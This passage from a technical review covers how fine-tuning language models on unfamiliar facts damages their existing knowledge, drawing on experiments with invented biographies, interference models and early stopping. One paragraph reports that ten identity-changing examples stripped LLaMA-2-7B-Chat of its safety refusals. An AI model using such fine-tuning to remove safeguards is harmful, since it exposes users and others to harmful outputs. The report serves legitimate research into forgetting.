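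Page counts are a rougher measure than sampled answers because they rank facts the same way for every model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three popularity groups by the number of Wikidata statements about each. GPT-5.4's recall score rose from 0.24 in the least popular group to 0.39 in the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. For a model like Llama 4 Scout, sorting by popularity would do little to separate known facts from unknown ones.

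Sampled answers can also overstate how well a model knows a fact. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes cases in which more than 80% of a model's sampled answers agreed but its answers to related questions did not support them. Another model rated the facts' popularity out of 10, and the median was about 7 for facts with strong support from related questions and about 4 for those with weak support. Popularity may therefore capture some differences in knowledge that repeating the same question misses.

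The best choice also depends on the purpose of the training. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* reports a test in which models learned 100 changed facts while training on 100 existing ones. Popular existing facts protected the model's other knowledge better than random or rare ones. The original model had answered all the test questions correctly, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B suggest that well-known training facts work best for such questions.

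The three main studies are consistent with the view that facts a model can recall make better training data than facts it can barely recall or doesn't know. Among the facts it can recall, those it gets right only sometimes seem to add the most. The MMLU history questions, which Ghosal and colleagues sorted by the model's own loss, fit this pattern less well, because training on the most familiar 30% worked better than training on the full set. With PaLM 2-S, by contrast, the natural mix beat HighlyKnown facts by 3 points.

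The multiple-choice format may explain the difference, since the model only has to pick one of the listed answers. Or the most familiar 30% may have included many questions that Llama 7B and Mistral 7B answered unreliably, which would make those questions more like MaybeKnown than HighlyKnown. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to grade the same questions by popularity, loss and repeated sampling, then train on narrow bands of each.

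## Experiments with invented biographies

Popularity, loss and repeated sampling only provide estimates of what a model knows. Researchers can avoid estimating by writing biographies of invented people and choosing which ones to train a model on, so they know which facts were in its training data and how often each appeared.

### Knowledge fixed by construction

Most of these experiments follow a method from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), in which Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with six attributes each. They picked each attribute at random, independently of the others and with all values equally likely. They then tested the trained model with one question about each attribute of each person.

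Assigning attributes at random removes the clues that real facts contain. A real name is often a clue to nationality, and a real birthplace to language, so a model can sometimes work out a fact it has never read. This may be why Li and colleagues found that up to 8% of Unknown questions became answerable after training on other facts. An invented person's name is unrelated to their employer, so a model that names the right employer has either read it or guessed. With 200 equally common employers, a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

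Kaplan and colleagues found a 15-point loss with real facts, so the basic effect is not limited to invented people. The details may still differ, because real facts support one another. A well-known person appears in thousands of texts alongside related places and events, whereas an invented person has a handful of unconnected attributes. Gekhman and colleagues also pointed out that most new facts concern subjects the model has already encountered. Testing whether the details carry over requires running the same design with both kinds of fact, which two teams have done.

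### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies with six attributes per person. The model had 44 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the numbers that represent individual tokens), which made it about one-thirtieth the size of the smallest model in the experiments with real questions.

The researchers judged what the model knew by comparing its loss with the no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss a model can achieve if it knows only how common each value is. With 200 equally common employers, the baseline is ln 200, or about 5.3.

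During pre-training, the loss on people in the training text first falls to about the baseline, as the model learns which employers exist and how often each one appears. The loss then plateaus for a while, during which the model can write a plausible biography but can't distinguish one person from another. It drops below the baseline only afterwards, as the model learns who worked where.

At the same point, the model's loss on people absent from its training data rises above the baseline, because it starts to give high probability to particular employers and birthplaces for them. Fine-tuning on new people therefore has to correct these existing wrong predictions as well as teach the right answers.

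### Old facts can collapse before the model learns new ones

Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed, although some of it survived. Fine-tuning on people the model had already read about did not have this effect, so resuming training alone did not cause the damage. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped, but accuracy still dropped sharply at first.

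A separate experiment suggests that the model still stores these facts but loses access to most of them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, and later rose to only about 20%.

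The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each briefly on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves had no people in common, so the retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not supply the tested facts. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. By this measure, about 4% of the answers could not be recovered at the end of training, although without the retraining the model would have answered most of the questions incorrectly.

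In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues, again including Zucchet, looked for the conditions that produce a collapse. They pre-trained a small model on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, they split the possible answers in half and used a different half for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model lost old facts slowly and still recalled 94% of them after 1,000 steps. When all the new answers came from the second group's half, recall of the first group fell to 53% by step 30, while recall of the second group barely fell. Recall of the first group then rose to 93% without any further training on that group, before slowly declining to 75%.

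In an attention-only version of the model, recall of the first group fell to 12%. Yet for 86% of that group's facts, the model still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in the same half. Its answers had shifted toward the kind that the new people had, but it could still distinguish between people in the first group.

Recall here also depended on the number of new people. In the version where recall fell to 53% with 500 new people, it stayed above 90% with 125 or 250. Zheng and colleagues used 20,000 new people, 40 times as many as Palit and colleagues. This may help explain why Zheng and colleagues saw a collapse even though biographies do not normally divide the answers in this way.

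Training on new facts does not always cause an early collapse. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 only on Unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best epoch, and most of the damage came later. A large model's best-known facts may withstand the first updates better than those of a small model trained only on invented biographies.

### Replacing one kind of fact

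Dang and colleagues tested whether it matters which facts are unknown, as well as how many. They started from the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. Each person had an English first name and a Chinese surname to reduce overlap with real people.

The model was first trained on biographies of 2,000 of these people. The known training questions covered half of them, and the test questions covered the other half. The unknown training questions covered the remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies the model had not been trained on.

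For each person in the known training questions, the researchers worded the biography in 50 different ways. For each person in the test questions, they used between 5 and 50 wordings, so that the model would know some people well and others poorly. This probably explains why even a model fine-tuned only on known facts answered just 44–65% of the test questions correctly.

That model was the baseline. For each of four other models, the researchers replaced all the training questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people and left the questions about the other three unchanged. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions graded HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown.

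| Attribute with unknown facts | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Major | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Training on unknown birth years cut accuracy on birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%, and accuracy on each of the other attributes also fell by about half or more. The models still did better than random guessing. The model trained on unknown universities was right 17.9% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess among the 50 universities.

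Accuracy on the three untouched attributes fell by less than 4 points in all but one case, where it rose slightly. Accuracy on the real questions fell by an average of 3.5 points, or 18% of the original score. This is a much larger proportional loss than on the untouched attributes, for which training still included known facts.

Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by about the same amount however long the model was trained. On average, it was 51.9% lower than in the comparison model after one epoch, 54.3% lower after three and 48.5% lower after twenty. The model could answer only about half of the unknown training questions after three epochs, but over 95% after twenty. If the harm came only from fitting unknown facts, as the PaLM 2 results suggest, the gap should have widened.

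Part of the gap may therefore arise because the comparison model trained on 1,000 known birth years and the other model trained on none. This would match Gekhman and colleagues' finding that, at the best epoch, replacing Known examples with Unknown ones lowered accuracy mainly by removing useful examples. It is a weaker explanation for the losses on real questions, since neither model had trained on questions of those kinds.

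### A few unknown facts, all of one kind

Dang and colleagues also raised the share of unknown questions about one attribute in steps. They did this in two series, one of which kept the remaining known questions about that attribute while the other deleted them. Comparing the two shows whether the overall share of unknown facts determines the damage. The table shows what some of the training sets contained when the attribute was birth year.

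| Unknown birth years | Known birth years | Known facts about other attributes | Unknown share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 3,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3,000 | 3.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 3,000 | 12.5% |
| 500 | 0 | 3,000 | 14.3% |

The first two sets contain the same unknown facts, which make up almost the same share of each set. Yet the models trained without known questions about the attribute consistently did worse, even with few unknown facts, and they also did worse on the real questions. The share of unknown facts therefore does not by itself determine the damage.

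In the version of the paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, Dang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity within one kind of fact drives hallucination more strongly than the overall proportion of new facts. The amount of unknown data still matters, because accuracy also fell as the unknown share rose in the series that kept the known questions.

The result suggests that even a small share of unknown facts can do harm if they are all of one type. Suppose 97% of a company's training examples contain facts the model knows, and the other 3% all give release dates for new products. The model may become much worse at release dates in general.

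It is less certain how much of this harm comes from the unknown facts, because deleting the known questions about birth years also removes all practice at answering such questions correctly. A model trained on no birth-year questions at all would show how much harm the lack of practice does by itself, but both series start at 5% unknown. If such a model also did badly, the lack of known examples would explain much of the harm. Either way, a developer would have the same reason to include some known examples of every kind of fact.

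### Unknown people in reasoning tasks

Users often ask questions that require knowing a fact and reasoning about it. Dang and colleagues wrote twelve such tasks, three for each attribute. In the training examples, the answer states the fact and then the reasoning. For example, the answer to a question about someone's field of study states that the person majored in dentistry and that dentistry belongs to medicine, then concludes "medicine".

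They trained a comparison model on known people in every task, and on direct questions about the four attributes. They then trained twelve more models, replacing the known people with unknown ones in a different task each time. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement for five of the twelve tasks.

| Task | All people known | Unknown people in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Which field does the person's major belong to? | 77.3% | 60.3% |
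| Do two people's majors belong to the same field? | 77.6% | 57.3% |
| What are the odd-positioned letters in the first word of the major? | 70.7% | 14.1% |
| What year is the tenth anniversary of the person's death? | 67.7% | 9.1% |
| Which of two people died first? | 91.4% | 84.9% |

Accuracy on the task with unknown people fell in all twelve cases, by 31 points on average. The drops were smaller on tasks with only two possible answers, such as which of two people died first, partly because a model that has lost the fact can still guess correctly half the time. Accuracy fell by no more than 5 points on any of the other eleven reasoning tasks in any run.

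These results are further evidence that the model retains facts even when it can use them in only some kinds of question. The anniversary task requires the model to recall a person's death year and add ten. After training on unknown people in this task, the model got only 9.1% of anniversaries right, but when asked directly for death years, it answered 66.9% correctly, slightly more than the comparison model. Likewise, the model that could rarely spell out letters from a person's major still named the field of that major 79.0% of the time.

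The researchers also report that accuracy fell more on direct questions than on the other reasoning tasks, but the evidence for this is uneven. Much of the average loss on direct questions about the same attribute comes from questions about majors, where accuracy was 29.7% in the comparison model and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% in the others. Accuracy on majors fell to 16.5% even when the changed task was about birth years, so some of this variation probably has little to do with which task contained the unknown people.

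Reworded questions give clearer evidence of where the damage spreads. Dang and colleagues rewrote each reasoning task in several ways and measured how much training on unknown people had lowered accuracy. The average drop was about 26% on the original wording and about 19% on questions with nearly the same words and the same meaning. It was still about 17% when the words were nearly the same but the meaning changed, such as asking who died later instead of who died first. When the questions were thoroughly reworded but kept their meaning, the drop was only about 7%. Shared words therefore mattered much more than shared meaning, which fits the team's separate finding that training on unknown facts shifts the model's attention from the subject's name to the rest of the question.

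### Do real facts behave the same way?

Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with real questions about capitals, occupations, headquarters and the languages of creative works. The table compares the average relative falls in accuracy with those from the experiment on invented people.

| Test questions | Invented people | Real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the unknown facts | −54.3% | −36.9% |
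| The three other kinds | −2.7% | −3.3% |
| Questions from across EntityQuestions | −17.7% | −6.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, and the team reports similar trends when it varied the share of unknown facts. This is good evidence that the damage is concentrated in one kind of fact whether or not the people are invented. The losses in that kind were smaller with real facts, though, while the difference in the other three kinds was too small to matter. The two experiments also differed in the number of training questions and in how firmly the model knew the test facts, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from using invented people.

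Palit and colleagues compared two kinds of new fact by training the same pre-trained model, the open one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on each. One set gave four attributes for each of 250 invented people. The other contained 1,415 facts about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. In both cases, they tracked the model's recall of 422 real facts that were not included in this training.

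| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% | – |
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 100% |

Both sets seriously damaged the model's existing knowledge, but at different times. With invented people, the model lost most of its old facts when it had learned almost no new ones, and later recovered some of the old ones. With real products, the losses grew as the model learned the new facts and continued after it had learned them all. The pattern with real products is closer to what Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues saw with real questions.

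Palit and colleagues say the difference arises because randomly assigned attributes remove clues to the answer. The name of a car model suggests that its manufacturer is a carmaker, but an invented person's name gives no hint of their employer. They acknowledge that the two sets also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pre-trained model. They also chose new answers that began with different tokens from the old ones. This choice made the collapse much worse in their small models, so ordinary fine-tuning data may do less damage than either set did. Invented biographies therefore reliably show whether new facts can damage old ones, but they are a poorer guide to how suddenly the damage comes and how much of it lasts.

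## Why learning new facts damages old answers

Learning new facts damages a model's old answers whether the facts are real or invented, but measuring accuracy alone cannot show how the damage happens. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which predict different patterns of damage.

One possible explanation is the habit that worried Schulman and Goldberg. Fine-tuning trains a model to answer every question, so the model may learn to answer without drawing on what it knows. If this explains the damage, any large set of unknown facts should do about the same harm.

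The damage could also occur because the model shifts its attention from the subject to the rest of the question, as in Ghosal and colleagues' theory of one-layer models. If so, attention to the subject's name should fall as accuracy falls, and holding attention steady should prevent the damage.

Interference is a third possibility. The model stores all its facts in the same weights, so a change that stores one fact also alters its answers about other subjects, especially those it represents in a similar way. If this is the cause, learning new facts should do the most damage to old answers about similar subjects.

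Finally, the model may run short of capacity. If it can hold only so many facts, new ones must displace old ones once it is nearly full, regardless of topic. More than one of these processes could occur in the same model.

### City-like names and random identifiers

To distinguish between the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of new facts a model learned and the names of the places in those facts. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Each new fact gave the country of an invented place, and every question was worded "Which country is … located in?"

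The researchers invented two kinds of places. For the first, they split real place names into tokens and recombined them, turning Bergamo and Pasadena into Bergadena, for example. They discarded any name that matched a real place. The second kind had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers assigned each place a random country, with all countries about equally common. With both kinds, the model learned every new fact and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly.

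With random identifiers, accuracy on held-out known questions fell by 0 to 4 percentage points from its peak, whether the model learned a thousand facts or a million. With city-like names, accuracy fell by several points even with few new facts, and by 39 points with a million.

The names in the new facts mattered much more than the answers. A further test with a million facts replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random labels. The model lost 38 to 41 points when it learned facts about city-like places, whichever kind of answer it learned, and about 4 points when random identifiers replaced the place names.

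A shortage of capacity cannot explain this difference, because the model stored the same number of facts in both cases. Choosing one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so a million such choices take 7.6 million bits, or one bit for every 200 of the model's parameters. The experiment does not show what happens when a model is nearly full.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's representations of all four kinds with those of real cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a name belonged to a city. The estimate averaged 0.91 for real cities.

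| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Estimated probability of being a city | Loss after learning 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more the invented names resembled real cities, the more the model forgot. The similarities in the table come from the last layer, but the order was the same in every layer after the earliest ones, and in two smaller repetitions. The classifier's results were less reliable. They were erratic in the middle layers, and their order was different in one of the repetitions.

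These results favour interference, but city-like names also differ from identifiers in the clues they give about the country. A place whose name ends in "-ville" is probably in France or a country with French or English place names. The researchers assigned countries at random, which trained the model to ignore such clues. If the model had partly relied on them for real places, it could get those answers wrong even with its stored facts intact. Replacing tokens removes some of the clues, so this would also produce the order in the table. Researchers could test this explanation by giving each invented place a country that suits its name.

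### Can a habit of guessing explain the results?

This experiment contradicts the simplest version of the habit explanation. The model learned a million answers it had no basis for, all about random identifiers, and kept nearly all its old answers. Rewarding an answer every time is also harmless by itself, because training only on known facts does the same and left accuracy on held-out known questions almost unchanged.

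The model could still be learning a more selective habit. Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like a city, so the model could learn to treat such strings as codes with arbitrary answers. From names like Bergadena, it could instead learn to name a country for any city without relying on what it has stored, which would affect its answer for Milan. Names with some tokens replaced look less like cities and would teach this habit more weakly, which would also explain the order in the table.

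The effect of scale is harder to explain by a habit of guessing. Models learn the format of short answers within an epoch or two, and we might expect the habit to form about as quickly. Yet the loss grew from about 10 points with 10,000 city-like places to 39 points with a million. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a larger training set also means more updates, which could have kept strengthening the habit.

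Examining the wrong answers would be a better test. If the model has learned to guess, its mistakes about Milan should mostly be countries that are common answers overall. If new facts interfere with old ones, its mistakes should tend to be the countries assigned to the invented places whose representations are most similar to Milan's.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to untrained relations, which still gives the habit explanation some support. Kaplan and colleagues used only one relation here, so their results cannot show whether interference also spreads to untrained relations.

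### How the representations of real places move

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much the model's representations of held-out real places drifted while it learned 10,000 new facts. For each place, they took the representation at the last token of its name, in the 14th of the model's 28 layers. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between this representation and the same one before fine-tuning.

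Drift in the model's representations reached about 5% (a turn of roughly 18 degrees) during the first epoch whichever names the model was learning, probably because the model was adapting to the question format. It stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11% (roughly 27 degrees) with city-like names. Drift also stayed near 5% when the model learned city-like names with self-distillation, a training method that limits changes in the model's output probabilities and that prevented most of the forgetting.

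The representations of the places also moved relative to one another. If they had all moved together, the model might still have been able to tell the places apart. The similarity between two real places changed by about 0.07 on average in ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.02 with self-distillation. The real places also became less similar to the invented ones, as if the model were separating the two groups.

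Drift therefore accompanied forgetting but may not have caused it. The same weight changes could have shifted the representations and separately made the answers wrong. Researchers could test this by restoring the original representations in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the correct answers return.

### Facts in an associative memory

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as an associative memory, a single table of numbers that links subjects to answers. Each subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The table W is the sum, over all stored facts, of the answer's vector multiplied by the subject's key. To answer a question about x, the model gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest:

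score of y for x = u_yᵀ W k_x

Looking up a subject retrieves only its own answer when its key is perpendicular to all the others. But a model stores far more facts than its vectors have dimensions, so the keys have to overlap, and each lookup also picks up traces of other facts.

A training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, adds η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ to the table. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. For an old subject h, the step changes the score of answer y by

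η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way. The middle part concerns only the answers. The last part is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, which equals their cosine similarity if the keys have length 1. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. The model loses the fact about Milan once some other country scores higher than Italy.

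This account fits two other findings. As the model becomes sure of a new fact, ū approaches u_a and the disturbance shrinks, which would explain why the damage levelled off once the model had learned the Unknown facts. An old answer is also easier to overturn when it is only slightly ahead of the alternatives, and the models did lose more of their MaybeKnown facts than of their HighlyKnown ones.

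The measured similarities allow a rough check of the formula. If a training step raises the score of Greece by 1 for an invented place, the formula predicts that it also raises the score of Greece for a real city, on average by 0.45 when the invented place has a random identifier and by 0.71 when it has a city-like name. The predicted effect is 1.58 times as large with city-like names, but the loss of accuracy was 4.9 times as large. The formula correctly predicts that city-like names do more damage, but it underestimates the difference.

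Losses need not be proportional to the disturbance, because a small disturbance may leave the top answer unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also give an approximate rule for the chance of losing a fact:

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

The margin m is the old answer's lead over its closest rival, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject. The function g is decreasing, so old answers with large margins are safer. The reasoning is that the disturbances from many new facts add up like random steps in different directions, so their total grows with the square root of the number of facts.

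The paper does not specify the exact shape of g. The estimates below assume a bell curve and the same margin for every old fact, with the margin chosen so that random identifiers cause a 2.1-point drop at 10,000 facts.

| Invented names | Estimated loss, 10,000 facts | Measured loss, 10,000 facts | Estimated loss, 1 million facts | Measured loss, 1 million facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 2.1 (by choice) | 2.1 | 42 | about 4 |
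| City-like, two tokens replaced | 5.7 | 3.8 | – | – |
| City-like, one token replaced | 7.6 | 7.2 | – | – |
| City-like | 9.9 | 10.3 | 45 | 39 |

The formula's estimates for 10,000 facts are fairly close. For a million facts, it predicts that random identifiers do almost as much harm as city-like names, but they did about a tenth as much. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and the million-fact estimates show why it should not be used to predict the amount of forgetting.

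The most likely cause is the similarity of 0.45 for random identifiers, which is not negligible. Much of it may come from a component that the representations of all names share. The new facts were spread evenly over the countries, so changes along this component should raise each country's score after some examples and lower it after others, and mostly cancel. Lasting damage would then depend on how much particular pairs of names overlap beyond this component, which the raw similarity overstates for random identifiers. The derivation misses this cancellation because it assumes that every new fact has a different answer. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but the drift measurements show that they move.

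### Evidence that attention changes

Dang and colleagues measured how much attention their models gave to a person's name when producing the first token of an answer. They averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where this attention was strongest. As they raised the share of unknown facts about one attribute, attention to names fell along with accuracy. Both fell faster when the training set contained no known facts about that attribute.

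Next, they penalised changes in the outputs of the attention layers during training. This substantially reduced the damage to answers, both on questions of the same kind as the unknown facts and on the real questions from EntityQuestions. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation.

One result on the real questions does not fit this explanation, because the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the subject fell further than it did without the penalty. To investigate, Dang and colleagues applied the same penalty to a model that trained only on known facts. Attention to names was 9.2% lower and accuracy 3.7% lower than after ordinary training on those facts. Training on known facts evidently increases attention to names, and the penalty suppresses this increase as well as preventing declines.

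The penalty may also work for reasons unrelated to where the model attends. An attention layer's output depends on both how it weights the earlier tokens and what information it passes on from them, so a penalty on the output restrains both. These models also trained for longer, up to ten epochs instead of three, and stopped once they answered more than 95% of the training questions correctly.

How the damage spread to reworded reasoning questions is further evidence, because it followed shared words more than shared meaning. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original wording, but by only 5.9% on questions that had a different meaning and shared 52% of their tokens with it. Dang and colleagues argue that the attention the name loses goes to the words around it, so other questions with the same words are affected too. But interference would produce a similar pattern, because questions with similar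 wording also tend to have similar representations.

The results with random identifiers are a serious problem for the attention explanation. Questions about invented places had the same wording as questions about real ones. If unknown facts simply moved attention from the name to that wording, a million of them should have done great damage even when the names were random identifiers. To fit the results, the shift in attention would have to depend on what the name looks like.

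### Collapse without a change in attention

Zucchet and colleagues, who also suspected changes in attention, found almost none while their small model's accuracy on the original people collapsed. They fine-tuned the model on biographies of 4,000 new people and measured how strongly the last token of a name attended to the rest of the name, how much attention the name and the surrounding text received when the model predicted an attribute, and how concentrated its attention was overall. They point out that these measurements leave out the information that attention passes on.

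They then reproduced the collapse in a network with no attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned to match each of 8,192 random vectors, which stood for names, with one of 30 possible answers. When they trained it on new pairs, it quickly lost the old ones. More new pairs made the forgetting worse, and mixing in old pairs only partly helped, just as in the language model.

A collapse can therefore happen without a shift in attention. Subjects also need not resemble one another to interfere. The small network's name vectors were random, but they had only 64 dimensions, so any two typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.125, positive or negative. With thousands of facts, these small overlaps add up.

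The two teams' attention results may conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different baselines. Zucchet and colleagues compared the model with itself before fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared models that had learned unknown facts with one that had learned known facts. Training on known facts increases attention to names, so the models trained on unknown facts could attend less to names than the model trained on known facts, even if their attention had not fallen below its starting level.

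The training text differed too. Zucchet and colleagues used biographies in both stages, so the model could keep retrieving facts the same way. Dang and colleagues switched from biographies to questions, so their models had to learn during fine-tuning to retrieve a fact from a question. Known facts should be better for teaching this, because attending to the name leads the model to an answer it already stores. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning the small model on questions and measuring its attention before and after.

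Palit and colleagues studied a transformer built only from attention layers, so any damage had to come from those layers. They found evidence that most of the change behind the collapse came from the weights that determine what information the layers pass on, and little came from the weights that determine where the layers attend. This would explain why a penalty on the layers' outputs can reduce forgetting without preserving attention to names.

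### Erased facts and facts out of reach

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may have lost the fact or may only be failing to retrieve it. Gekhman and colleagues found in *Inside-Out* that models also fail to retrieve stored facts when nobody has deliberately taught them new ones.

Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recover such facts. Letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they could complete in the original Wikipedia context but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts they could not complete even in context. The models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

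The same tests would work for comparing models before and after fine-tuning on new facts, which these studies did not do. If a fine-tuned model places Milan in Greece when it has to answer immediately, yet reliably chooses Italy from a list of plausible countries, it has probably kept the fact. Failing both tests would be weaker evidence that the fact is gone, since another method might still recover it.

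Zheng and colleagues tested fine-tuned models and recovered nearly all the lost facts about invented people through brief retraining. Part of their motivation came from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which had been trained for safety. The model at first refused every harmful request in a standard test, but it refused none after ten epochs of training on just ten examples designed to change its identity. The researchers thought it implausible that so few examples could erase extensive safety training, and concluded that models often keep the underlying knowledge but lose the ability to apply it to a task.

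The work of Palit and colleagues suggests how facts can become inaccessible and then return. When all the new answers come from one half of the possible answers, each new fact pushes the model towards that half early in training. The keys of all facts have something in common, so the representations of old facts move in the same direction. The model then favours the new answers over the correct ones for old facts whose answers are in the other half.

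A step called normalisation makes this worse by rescaling each representation to a fixed length, so when the shared part grows, the part that identifies an individual fact shrinks. Suppose the individual part has a length of 1 and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has a length of 3. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the individual part is 0.32 long. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it. If the shift falls to 0.5, the individual part rises to 0.89 after rescaling, and the model can recall many of the old facts again.

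Palit and colleagues confirmed that the shift caused the collapse. For each attribute, they calculated how the scores of the possible answers had changed on average across the old facts, then subtracted this average change from the scores for each fact. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline from changes specific to each fact, which accumulated during training.

They tried something similar with OLMo 2, where the old facts were real. They removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This brought back most of the lost facts, including those the model had been losing steadily while it learned about real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the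 edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that was equally accurate on the new ones.

The collapse that Palit and colleagues found depended on which answers the new facts had, but the type of answer made little difference in Kaplan and colleagues' results. The two studies can be reconciled if the known examples that Kaplan and colleagues kept in their training sets prevented a general shift away from real countries. The damage they measured would then come mainly from disturbances to individual facts. Real places also moved relative to one another, which fits this explanation because a shared shift would have moved them together.

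Even those disturbances can leave the old facts stored. In the associative memory, the entry that links Milan to Italy remains after the model learns about Bergadena, but new entries outweigh it. Researchers can find and subtract a shift that all the old facts share without knowing what each fact was. Thousands of separate disturbances are much harder to undo, because each old fact needs its own correction, and finding it may require knowing the lost answer.

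## Early stopping and other ways to limit the damage

Developers can limit the damage without knowing exactly what causes it. In most of the experiments with real questions, performance fell as the model fitted the Unknown examples, so the simplest remedy is to stop training before it fits many of them.

### Stopping before the model learns the new facts

With early stopping, the developer saves a copy of the model after each epoch and keeps the one that scores highest on the development set. Gekhman and colleagues recommend this over training for a fixed number of steps. With PaLM 2-S, it avoided a loss of 4.2 points when half the training examples were Unknown and 11.7 points when all of them were.

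Stopping early can help even when the model partly knows all the training facts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown questions in runs of 10 to 25 epochs. Peak accuracy was 33.0% in every run, but final accuracy fell from 32.7% in the shortest run to 30.5% in the longest.

Early stopping limits the damage by leaving most of the new facts unlearned. That suits a developer who only wants the model to answer in a certain format, but not one who wants to update its knowledge.

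A developer can detect the damage only if the development set consists mainly of questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. Suppose a developer repeated the main experiment of Kaplan and colleagues with the small Qwen model and chose which copy to keep by averaging its accuracy on held-out known questions and on Unknown training examples. The developer would keep the final copy, which scores 78% and about 95%, for an average of about 86%. The earlier copy, from when accuracy on known questions peaked at 93%, would average only about 52% even if it had already learned a tenth of the new facts.

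A single stopping point may not suit every task. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when developers train a model on many tasks, because performance on each can peak at a different time. In Kaplan and colleagues' test on ordinary instructions, a model's replies earned their best ratings one epoch after its factual accuracy peaked, when that accuracy had already fallen by more than six points.

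Sometimes the damage comes too soon for early stopping to prevent it. When Dang and colleagues made one kind of fact entirely unknown, a single epoch did most of the harm. The small models trained on facts about invented people collapsed before they had learned much.

Early stopping also cannot make up for poor training data. At its best epoch, PaLM 2-S scored 37.5% when trained on Unknown facts and 43.6% when trained on MaybeKnown facts, a difference of about 640 correct answers. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* similarly found that less popular facts were worse training data, even when the stopping point was tuned for each training set.

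### Filtering out the new facts

Developers who do not want the model to learn the new facts can remove them before training. With PaLM 2-S, removing the Unknown examples barely lowered accuracy at the best epoch and prevented most of the later decline. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 also aligned their instruction-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pre-training.

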